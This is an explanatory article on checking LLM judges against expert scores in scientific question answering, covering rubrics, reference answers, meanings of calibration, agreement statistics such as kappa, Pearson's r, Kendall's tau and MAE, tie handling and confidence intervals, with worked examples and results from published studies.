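# Calibrating an LLM Judge against Experts in Scientific Question Answering, and What a High Correlation Shows

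## What is an LLM judge, and why check it against experts?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores each answer from another AI system, usually with a short explanation. Developers use one when answers vary too much in form for a simple program to check, as most answers to scientific questions do. The systems being tested may be language models alone or models that first retrieve passages from papers. Scientists in the field would be the natural choice to score the answers, but their time is scarce and expensive. They typically score only a sample, and developers use those scores to adjust the judge, test it, or both.

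### Kinds of scientific question

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, define scholarly question answering as answering questions using the scientific literature as the source of knowledge. The easiest questions ask for a fact stated in a single paper, such as the value of a cosmological parameter, or ask whether a biomedical abstract supports a given claim.

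Other questions call for a small literature review. For *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had researchers write questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience that require more than one paper to answer. A good answer runs to several paragraphs with citations, and two specialists would write different good answers.

Other questions ask for a derivation or an argument. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a question set from OpenAI, includes a plasma physics problem in which the electrons have different temperatures along and across a magnetic field. The system has to derive the relation between frequency and wavelength for waves travelling across the field, and then recover the known result for a cold plasma as a limiting case. Both the final formula and the steps leading to it matter here.

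Real question sets often mix these. For *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics*, Xu, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about five cosmology papers. Some require only a parameter, some need evidence from more than one source, and some need an interpretation based on deep knowledge of the field.

Exact match, the oldest automatic check, counts an answer as right only if its text equals the stored answer. This is enough when the possible answers form a fixed list, as with the yes-or-no and true-or-false questions that Asai and colleagues score by accuracy. It fails even on short physics answers, because a correct answer can be written in more than one way. In *StudyBench*, a set of textbook and olympiad problems, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a marker to treat "90 m" and "90 meters" as equal, and to do the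 same for d√(d/GM) and √(d³/GM). The marker must also accept "tidal forces" and "differential gravitational pull from the companion" as the same answer, but reject "radiation pressure". Chen and colleagues write matching rules for nine types of answer, but they send every answer the rules reject to a judge for a second check.

Looser scores such as F1 and ROUGE tolerate some rewording because they count the words or phrases that an answer shares with a stored one. But a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, and a correct paragraph in a specialist's own vocabulary may share few with the stored text. Grading a literature review or a derivation therefore requires reading the answer for its meaning.

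### One judging call

Xu and colleagues print their judge's whole prompt, which is short enough to make a good example. A program fills a template with the question, the system's answer, and an ideal answer that experts have approved (the reference answer). The template's fixed instructions tell the judge to act as an expert scientific evaluator and to assess only accuracy. They also contain a rubric, the written rule for scoring, which allows only two scores. An answer gets 100 if it contains the core factual content and conclusions of the ideal answer, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong or contradicts the ideal answer. Correct information beyond the ideal answer does not lower the score. The judge returns a written rationale and the score in a fixed format, and the program stores the score. A system's result is its average score over all the questions.

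Other developers fill the same slots differently. Wang and colleagues give each research question its own ten-point rubric, split into items that an answer either satisfies or does not. In the plasma problem, an answer earns half a point for recognising that a negative imaginary part in the susceptibility drives an instability. Asai and colleagues have two experts list the "key ingredients" of a correct answer to each computer science question, sorted into must-have and nice-to-have. These ingredients make up 60 per cent of the score, and general qualities such as length and citations make up the rest.

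The order of verdict and score differs too. Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to reason through each rubric item first and to write the total on the last line. A language model produces text from left to right, so reasons that come before a score can influence it, and reasons that come after can only defend it. (Many recent judges also reason at length before they write any visible text, which makes the order less important than it was.)

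A judge may also include a good deal of ordinary code. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which marks solutions to science olympiad problems, describes its judge as a pipeline. The model returns sub-scores, the evidence for them, the deductions and its confidence. Separate code then repairs formatting errors, checks each score against the maximum for that part, and adds up the total. Any figure for agreement with experts therefore applies to the combination of model version, template, rubric and code, and may not hold if one of them changes.

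### With or without a reference answer

The reference answer is optional, but leaving it out changes the judge's task. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses the same five-point rubric in two prompts. The first gives the judge only the student's solution. The second adds the reference final answer, the reference reasoning where it exists, and an explicit instruction to accept valid derivations that take another path.

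Without a reference answer, the judge has to produce the correct answer itself before it can grade a response. A question that is too hard for the system under test may well be too hard for the judge too. With a reference, the judge mostly has to compare two texts. Asai and colleagues use one of their evaluator models only where an expert-written answer exists, because they consider such evaluators less reliable without one.

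A judge's marks can be no better than the reference it grades against. Wang and colleagues require their judge to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even where it assesses the rubric as wrong. When such a judge agrees with experts, part of the agreement comes from both using the same rubric, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge would grade questions that have no rubric.

### One answer or two

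In all the calls so far, the judge marks one answer at a time, a format called direct assessment or pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the item-by-item rubric as a third format, because such a rubric replaces one overall number with a series of yes-or-no decisions.

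Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one, for people as well as for models. A literature review has no single correct form, so a marker may struggle to decide whether it deserves a 6 or a 7 but easily see that it is better than another review. But a comparison only ranks the answers, so one of them wins even if both are wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that training rewards, rubric-based grading and feedback to students all need absolute marks, and being good at picking the better answer doesn't show that a judge can provide them.

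### Who the experts are

"Expert" covers a wide range of people. Xu and colleagues relied on one cosmologist with more than ten years in the field. Zhao and colleagues recruited pairs of olympiad gold medallists. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found five markers through the freelance platform Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used researchers who had written the papers that the questions were about.

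Someone with a doctorate in the right discipline may still not know the topic. Hwang and colleagues therefore had markers choose questions close to their own expertise in one setting and write new questions on subjects they knew intimately in another. An example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues shows what close knowledge can catch. A system described how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. A developer of the system noted that the answer lacked crucial information, but the domain expert saw that the answer had left out the first test and explained that this mattered because most of the lessons for improving the array came from those tests.

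The experts also had different tasks. The cosmologist compared each answer with the ideal one and marked it correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues' medallists gave partial credit using official marking schemes and agreed on each score together. Hwang and colleagues' markers read three long reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed.

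That last task took 45 to 50 minutes per set of three reports. Hwang and colleagues collected 200 such sets and had two people rank each one, which comes to at least 300 hours of reading. A developer who adds a new system needs new marks for its answers, and an LLM judge can produce them overnight. That speed is the method's attraction, but it is also why the judge needs checking. *TAG* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts work an expert would reject removes quality control along with the bottleneck of expert review.

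Experts often contribute in two ways that are easy to confuse. They write the reference answers and rubrics that the judge uses, and they mark answers themselves so that the judge's marks can be checked against theirs. A benchmark can have expert-written reference answers and rubrics but no evidence that its judge marks as an expert would.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Developers who have used expert marks in this way tend to call their judge "calibrated". The word has at least three meanings.

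"Calibrated" can mean that someone tuned the judge's instructions on expert marks. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) is an early example. A language model drafts scoring criteria from a few labelled examples. The method tests the drafts against expert labels, keeps the better ones, and then revises them based on the judge's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues use "expert-calibrated" more broadly, since they adjusted the entire pipeline against the medallists' scores.

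Calibration can also mean leaving the judge as it is and using a formula to convert its scores to the experts' scale. If a judge gives 7 whenever experts give 6, subtracting one point corrects its scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) learns such a conversion from a small set of human ratings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) considers simple conversions, including one that shifts and rescales the judge's scores so that their mean and spread match those of human scores.

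In the third meaning, which comes from statistics, a judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it declares correct with 80 per cent confidence are correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses this definition because stated confidence is useful only if it shows which verdicts a human should review.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose experts accept 60 out of 100 answers, and a judge gives every answer a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Its probabilities match the observed frequency but don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Now suppose another judge ranks all the answers in the same order as the experts but scores each one ten points too high. Subtracting ten points would fix its scores, but no formula that preserves the order of the scores can correct a wrong ranking.

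*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses separate terms for the two ideas, "alignment" with human ratings and "probabilistic calibration". Many papers do not make this distinction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces calibration as alignment with human judgments, but then measures it by the gap between the judge's confidence and its rate of agreement with humans, which is the statistical notion. Xu and colleagues write that they calibrated their judge with their expert's marks, but do not define the term. Papers often leave it undefined, so readers have to work out from the methods what the developers did.

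### What people use a judge for

Ranking systems is the least demanding use of an LLM judge. Xu and colleagues wanted to know which of several retrieval set-ups to build into a larger research system, so they needed average scores in the right order. Random errors on single answers largely cancel in an average over many questions. A judge that is too strict by the same amount everywhere also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it lowers every system's score equally.

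Neither of these protections applies when a judge scores single answers. A student's grade, a reward during training, or a decision to show a scientist an answer without further review depends on one score, and errors in other scores don't offset an error in that one. The absolute score also matters, as well as the ranking, because someone has to decide whether the answer is good enough.

The most ambitious use of an LLM judge is to certify the reasoning as well as the result. *PhysElite* (2026) gives physics solutions separate scores for the final answer and the derivation. Each step of the derivation earns full, half or no credit, whether or not it follows the reference solution. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026), on quantum field theory and string theory, sets out five levels. The lowest requires only a correct claim, even if the reasoning behind it is absent or wrong. Higher levels require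 a connected chain of explanation, and then the intermediate steps that textbooks leave out. Many judges do not assess reasoning at all. Chen and colleagues instruct their judge that it is "not grading the derivation", so a right value counts as correct even if the argument for it is faulty.

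## How is agreement between a judge and experts measured?

To check a judge, a developer compares its scores with experts' scores for the same answers and summarizes their agreement as a number. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, lists nine measures that such studies commonly report. Each measure leaves out some information, so the same judge can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

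### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which the judge and the experts give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how often two markers would agree by chance. Suppose experts accept 95 of 100 answers, as can happen when the systems are good. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it agrees with them 95 per cent of the time.

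Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement as a fraction, and E is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts each assigned marks at random in their usual proportions. With two marks, E is the judge's acceptance rate times the experts' acceptance rate, plus the judge's rejection rate times the experts' rejection rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. For the judge that accepts everything, E is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. A is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

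Correcting for chance also matters when the marks are evenly balanced. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with labels for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, matched the label 66 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would match it about 50 per cent of the time, and the model's kappa was only 0.28.

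Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers deserve the same mark, because E is then close to 1 and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people who marked a model's answers to Japanese school mathematics questions agreed 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.00. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternative corrections that are more reliable on lopsided data. A low kappa on such data may mean that the judge can't recognise a bad answer, or only that the sample had too few bad answers to test this.

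Plain kappa also counts every disagreement equally, so on a ten-point scale a 9 against an 8 counts the same as a 9 against a 0. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a science benchmark, uses a version whose penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two scores.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Correlation* that chance-corrected measures such as kappa were designed to compare human markers, whose mistakes are partly random, while a model's mistakes tend to be systematic. For example, a judge might reject every correct answer that uses an unfamiliar notation, and do so again on every rerun. Kappa counts those errors but doesn't show that they share a cause.

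### Pearson's r and mean absolute error

For numerical scores, the most common statistic is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. Write x for the judge's scores, y for the experts' scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when a plot of the judge's scores against the experts' scores forms any rising straight line. If a judge adds 10 points to every score, its average x̄ also rises by 10, so each difference xᵢ − x̄ stays the same, and so does r. Suppose experts give three answers scores of 20, 50 and 80. A judge that gives 30, 60 and 90 has an r of 1, and so does a judge that compresses the scores towards the middle and gives 44, 50 and 56.

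Mean absolute error (MAE) picks up both of these faults. It is the average distance between the two scores, whichever is higher:

MAE = (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|

The first of those judges has an MAE of 10 points and the second an MAE of 16. MAE ignores the sign of each error, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore also reports signed bias, which is the same average with the signs left in and measures the judge's offset.

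The mean signed difference and the mean absolute error (MAE) are more informative together than alone. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, a panel of three judges scored answers 0.21 points lower than humans on average, on a five-point scale, with an MAE of 0.69. Adding 0.21 to every score would remove the offset but leave an MAE of at least 0.48, so most of the error has other causes. *M-GATE* treats the offset as harmless to the ranking of models, but that holds only if the panel is equally strict with all of them.

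A low MAE can mislead too. If every answer deserves between 70 and 80, a judge that always gives 75 is never more than 5 points off, yet it can't tell a better answer from a worse one. Pearson's r is undefined in this case because its formula divides by zero. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, the judge did give all 15 model-written solutions the same score on part of the rubric. *BenGER* also reports kappa for the pass-or-fail decision, because a judge whose scores correlate well with the experts' may still disagree with them about which solutions pass.

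### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b

A high Pearson's r does not guarantee that the judge and the experts rank the systems identically. Suppose experts give four systems average scores of 20, 50, 80 and 81, and the judge gives them 20, 50, 81 and 80. The correlation is 0.9996, but the judge ranks the wrong system first. The large gaps between the weak systems and the strong ones largely determine r, and the one-point swap at the top hardly changes it.

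Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson's r on the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. In the example two systems are each one rank out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs instead. C is the number of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The tau-b version adds terms for ties:

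τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

T₁ counts the pairs tied only in the judge's scores, and T₂ counts those tied only in the experts' scores. Four systems form six pairs. The judge orders five of them as the experts do and reverses the other, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) prefers tau-b because people use automatic scores to decide which of two systems is better.

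*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) compares human ratings of machine translation systems with BLEU, an automatic score based on shared words and phrases. For nine Latvian-to-English systems, r was 0.979 and tau was 0.833. If there were no ties, BLEU ranked 3 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human ratings. For eleven German-to-English systems, r was 0.923 but tau was 0.564, which under the same assumption means 12 of 55 pairs were reversed. For four Czech-to-English systems, r was 0.971, slightly lower than for the Latvian ones, but tau was 1.

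Rank statistics ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two neighbouring systems reduces the measured agreement equally whether they are 1 point apart or 40. They are also much less sensitive than Pearson's r to a single extreme value. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a judge counted errors in summaries of mental health records, and a human annotator checked them. Spearman's rho was 0.768 but Pearson's r was only 0.511, largely because of one summary in which the judge reported 100 errors and the annotator upheld 5. An extreme value can also inflate r. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one very high point to noisy made-up scores, and r rose to 0.99 while Kendall's tau was 0.82. Plotting the scores is the easiest way to spot either problem.

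### Three levels of agreement

When several systems answer the same questions, any of these statistics can measure agreement on single answers, on the answers to one question, or on whole systems.

Answer-level agreement compares the judge's marks with the experts' marks on individual answers, pooled across all questions and systems. It is the relevant measure when someone will act on single marks. The correlation can be high partly because some questions are harder than others, since the judge and the experts will both give low marks to most answers to a hard question.

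Within-question agreement removes that effect. It compares only the answers that different systems gave to the same question and then averages over the questions. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) writes it as

r_within = (1/M) Σ corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where M is the number of questions, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the judge's and the experts' scores for all the answers to question i. This shows whether the judge can pick the better answer. It ignores the absolute level, so a judge can rank the answers to every question perfectly and still fail answers that experts would pass.

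System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all the questions:

r_system = corr(x̄, ȳ)

Here x̄ and ȳ are lists of averages, with one entry per system. Everything that happened on single questions disappears before the correlation begins.

### A worked example

Three systems, A, B and C, each answer the same ten questions. The experts and the judge mark every answer correct or incorrect.

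| System | Experts mark correct | Judge marks correct | Score from experts | Score from judge | Matching marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 6 |
| B | 1–5 | 6–10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 0 |
| C | 1–8 | 3–10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6 |

The judge and the experts agree perfectly at the system level. Both give scores of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, so Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are all 1, and the MAE is 0.

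The judge and the experts, however, agree on only 12 of the 30 individual answers, or 40 per cent. For system A, they agree only on questions 5 to 10, where both mark the answer incorrect. For system B, they disagree about every answer. For system C, they agree only on questions 3 to 8, where both mark the answer correct.

The judge and the experts each mark 15 of the 30 answers correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The observed agreement is 0.4, which gives a kappa of (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. The negative value means that the judge matches the experts less often than coin tosses would on average.

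Within questions, the judge's marks correlate only weakly with the experts' marks. On questions 1, 2, 9 and 10, the experts give all three systems the same mark, so the correlation is undefined. On questions 3 and 4, the experts accept B and C while the judge accepts A and C, which gives an r of −0.5. On questions 5 to 8, r is 0.5. The average r over questions 3 to 8 is 0.17.

The averages match because, for each system, the judge wrongly rejects exactly as many answers as it wrongly accepts. Real judges are rarely this bad on single answers, but if one were, the system-level figure would not show it.

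### Ties

Scores on a coarse scale produce many ties. If experts give 100 answers a whole-number score from 1 to 5, at least 20 answers must share the same score. Elangovan and colleagues point out that such a scale is meant to rate each answer, not to rank it against the others, and that many ties make rank correlations hard to interpret.

For the same three systems, measured agreement depends heavily on the rule for ties. Each question gives three pairs of answers, for a total of 30 pairs. The experts call a tie in 18 pairs and prefer one answer in the other 12. Among those 12, the judge picks the experts' answer in 4, picks the other answer in 2, and calls a tie in 6. The judge also calls a tie in 8 of the 18 pairs that the experts tied.

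| Rule | Pairs right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that either side ties | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Drop the experts' ties, give half credit for the judge's ties | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Keep all pairs, count a shared tie as right | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Drop the experts' ties, count the judge's ties as wrong | 4 of 12 | 33% |

All four rules are defensible, so a percentage without its rule says little.

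Deutsch, Foster and Freitag show that tau-b can hide a large difference in how well two automatic scores handle ties. Suppose humans score six answers 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic score gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which assigns different values to the four tied answers and so gets six pairs wrong. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Variants of tau that leave out the humans' ties give the second score a perfect 1. They recommend counting all pairs and treating a shared tie as right, as in the third row of the table, which gives 93 per cent for the first score and 60 per cent for the second.

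Ties also make some within-question correlations undefined. Researchers usually drop those questions from the average, as with four of the ten in the worked example. Deutsch and colleagues found that this can favor a less precise score. When they rounded an existing automatic translation score into a few broad bands, difficult cases became ties and dropped out, and the average correlation on the remaining cases rose by a large margin. Researchers should therefore report how many questions a within-question average includes.

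Agreement between experts also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.0 per cent of pairs when a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement. They report 82.9 per cent agreement when such cases get half credit. But even if all the remaining pairs were such cases, half credit would raise agreement only to 77.5 per cent, so they must have given more credit than they describe.

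Comparing two statistics can also mislead if they treat ties differently. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that humans compared in pairs, Norman and colleagues report an agreement of 0.849 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but a kappa of only 0.511. Their agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that would explain only part of it if the three labels (first better, second better, tie) were equally common. E would then be one third, and the kappa formula would turn 0.849 into about 0.77. The different treatment of ties probably explains much of the rest.

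### How certain is a system-level correlation?

The sample size for a system-level correlation is the number of systems. If nine systems each answer 100 questions, they produce 900 answers, but the correlation has only nine data points. Adding questions makes each system's average more precise but doesn't add data points.

The usual way to put a confidence interval around r is the Fisher transformation. It converts r into a quantity z whose sampling distribution is close to a normal curve:

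z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of data points. A 95 per cent interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and the inverse transformation, r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), converts both ends back to correlations.

With nine systems, as in Xu and colleagues' cosmology comparison, an r of 0.99 gives a z of ½ ln(199) = 2.647 and a standard error of 1/√6 = 0.408. The interval for z runs from 1.847 to 3.447, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.95 to 0.998. With four systems, the same r would give an interval from about 0.60 to 0.9998. With three systems, as in the worked example, n − 3 is zero and the formula gives no interval. Using the 900 answers as the sample size, instead of the number of systems, would give an interval that is far too narrow, from 0.989 to 0.991.

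According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the formula assumes that the pairs of scores are independent draws from a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly that both sets of scores follow bell curves and have a linear relationship. Researchers in other fields sometimes use the interval when these assumptions do not hold. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction*, for example, applies it to genetic evaluations while noting that they are not independent.

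AI systems also fit these conditions poorly. Developers choose which systems to compare, several may share the same underlying model, and a deliberately weak baseline can score far below the rest. The interval from 0.95 to 0.998 is therefore a rough guide, and the uncertainty about other systems may well be larger.

For other statistics, researchers often use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random sample of answers or questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recompute the statistic each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* gives such an interval for each judge's kappa. A bootstrap over questions shows how much a result might change with different questions, but not how the judge would handle a new system, because the systems stay fixed.

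### When a second statistic changes the result

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) put 54 judges through two tests in turn. The judges and three human annotators compared answers with a reference answer and marked them 0, 0.5 or 1. The 1,994 answers came from six sets of questions, none of them about scientific research. SQuAD v2.0 tests reading comprehension, HotPotQA requires facts from more than one text, Coral consists of conversations, and TechQA covers technical support. DC767 asks about a collection of 767 PDF files, and EKRAG about corporate documents.

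The first test required an answer-level r of at least 0.80 with the average human mark. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed. The second test required a judge's average kappa to be no more than one standard deviation below the humans' average kappa among themselves, which was 0.801. Of those 36 judges, 27 also passed the second test.

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough, and they illustrate the point with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low throughout and has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. In their results, however, every judge with an r of at least 0.80 had a kappa above 0.70. Of these judges, the nine that failed the second test, which used kappa, had the nine lowest correlations, from 0.800 to 0.823. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would therefore have selected the same 27 judges without using kappa.

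The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and the human average shifts slightly depending on which judge is in the comparison. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754. With a limit of half a standard deviation, 18 judges would have passed, and 33 would have passed with a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, the usual limit for statistical significance.

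## How are expert annotations used to tune a judge?

Developers use expert marks to choose a judge, rewrite its rubric, give it worked examples, convert its scores or retrain it. A few dozen marks may be enough to choose a judge, while retraining usually takes thousands. Whichever method they use, developers need separate marks to measure how well the tuned judge agrees with experts.

### Choosing a judge model and a prompt

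In the simplest method, the developer runs several candidate judges, unmodified, on answers that experts have already marked and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts.

The best judge may differ by criterion. Asai and colleagues compared scores from two versions of Prometheus, a family of open models trained to evaluate text, with experts' five-point scores. Prometheus BGB generally worked well, but it sometimes scored relevance much higher than the experts did, especially for answers from GPT-4o. They therefore used it for organization and coverage, and Prometheus v2 for relevance. The experts also scored overall usefulness, but the available judges scored it too high, so Asai and colleagues left it out of the automatic evaluation.

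The best available judge may still agree poorly with experts. On organization and coverage, Prometheus BGB gave the experts' exact score about half the time, with answer-level correlations between 0.10 and 0.34. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, and the ranking of the systems didn't change. But the judge scored the organization of one OpenScholar version 0.22 points too high and that of another 0.18 points too low, a combined shift of 0.4 points that could reverse a close result.

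A judge model that works well on one set of questions may also fail on another. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested 17 open models as judges on two university exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning. Two people had marked every student's work. The models' errors on the two exams were almost uncorrelated (Spearman's rho = −0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the weakest judge on the first exam and tied for best on the second.

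### Revising the rubric after reading disagreements

The developer reads the answers on which the judge and the experts differ most, looks for a cause, and changes the judge's instructions. The judge might, for example, reject correct results in unfamiliar units or accept derivations that skip a necessary assumption. Its written rationale often shows what went wrong.

In *GradeLegal* (2026), a study of German legal exams, a structured rubric brought LLM judges substantially closer to expert grades than a sample solution alone did. But even with all the material in the prompt, GPT-5 reached an agreement of only 0.599 in criminal law, compared with 0.911 in public law, where it matched human agreement.

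A new instruction can also do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix. Habibullah and colleagues added a short "strict grader" preamble, as an instructor might after seeing generous marks. They told the judge to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never to give partial credit if the code did not run. On the computer vision exam, which had 35 marks, the average error rose to 8 marks or more for 14 of the 17 open models. Three of them gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 also became less accurate, but they continued to grade.

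On the machine learning exam, the same preamble made ten models worse at judging and seven better. Most of the judges had been too generous on that exam, so making them harsher partly offset their errors. A developer who tested the preamble only on that exam, with one of the seven models that improved, would have concluded that it worked.

The ban on partial credit contradicted the rubric, which awarded it. In two runs that Habibullah and colleagues annotated by hand, the rationale listed partial credit for 20 and 43 per cent of the submissions that scored zero. A reader can find this fault in the rationales, but the average error shows only that something is wrong.

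### Putting marked examples in the prompt

A prompt can also show the judge how experts score answers by including one or more worked examples, each with a question, an answer and the expert's score. The examples require only a few expert scores, but the developer needs more to check that the examples help.

In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) tested this with judges that are now several generations old. Seven language models answered 154 questions from ten computer science exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, on subjects from databases to the theory of computation. The lecturers, who had generally written the questions, marked the answers as they would mark a student's. They didn't see the models' names but knew they were marking machine-written answers. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, earned 59.4 per cent of the marks, compared with a student average of 45.3 per cent.

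Mixtral, Llama 3 and GPT-4V then served as judges. Mixtral and GPT-4V had also answered the exam questions. Each judge received zero, one or two examples, with or without a reference answer. The examples came from the same question, another question in the same exam, or a different exam, and always from a different system than the one being marked. The table gives Pearson's r between the judge's marks and the lecturers' marks on single text-only questions, with examples from the same question.

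| Judge | Reference answer | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | No | 0.232 | 0.352 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral | Yes | 0.311 | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Llama 3 | No | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 0.603 | 0.672 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4V | No | 0.607 | 0.605 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4V | Yes | 0.696 | 0.653 | 0.717 |

For Llama 3 and GPT-4V, a reference answer alone helped slightly more than two examples alone. Examples helped less once the judge had a reference, and sometimes hurt. Two examples from a different exam reduced Mixtral's r from 0.311 to 0.255.

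A judge may fail because it copies the example's score. With one example from the same question and no reference answer, Mixtral and GPT-4V repeated the example's score 25 per cent of the time, and Llama 3 13 per cent. Some of these matches must be correct, since two answers can deserve the same score. But Mixtral and GPT-4V did worse with an example from the same question than with one from a different question, as copying would produce. Adding a second example or a reference answer reduced the problem.

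When GPT-4V judged without reference answers, it ranked itself above Claude in every setting. The lecturers had put Claude ahead by only 1.2 percentage points, so the error was small but consistent. With references, GPT-4V could place Claude first. It still ranked Qwen above Mixtral, although the lecturers had scored Mixtral 5.7 points higher.

The judges' other weaknesses varied. GPT-4V agreed least with the lecturers on Claude's answers (r = 0.48) and most on Llava's, the weakest system (r = 0.81). It did better on hard questions than on easy ones, while Mixtral and Llama 3 did better on easy ones. Mixtral was far too generous. With no reference or examples, it gave full marks to about two thirds of the answers, but the lecturers had given full marks to only 18 per cent of those.

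Dinh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.948 in their abstract. That figure is based on whole-exam totals, with one data point for each system on each exam, so errors on single questions can cancel out. The judge was GPT-4V, given a reference answer and one example from a different exam. The same set-up had an r of 0.701 on single text-only questions, where the best set-up reached 0.727.

Newer judges do somewhat better on university coursework. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three recent models with instructors on 3,041 grades and found correlations from 0.785 to 0.815. Students wrote these answers, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. On Habibullah and colleagues' computer vision exam, the best judge, a Gemini 3 Flash model, differed from the mean of two human graders by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35. The two humans differed from each other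 by 2.61 marks. Comparing a judge with the average of two people favours the judge, but this judge also beat a human grader in a fairer test.

Even recent judges have offsets that vary by topic. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored answers about software architecture 1.16 points too low and answers about Spring Boot, a programming framework, 0.32 points too high. Its average offset was −0.55 points, but correcting for this by adding 0.55 to every score would roughly halve the software architecture error and more than double the Spring Boot error.

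### Fitting a map from judge scores to expert scores

The simplest way to map a judge's scores to the experts' scores is to add a constant, which takes few expert annotations to estimate. A more flexible mapping can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more annotations and can fit noise in them.

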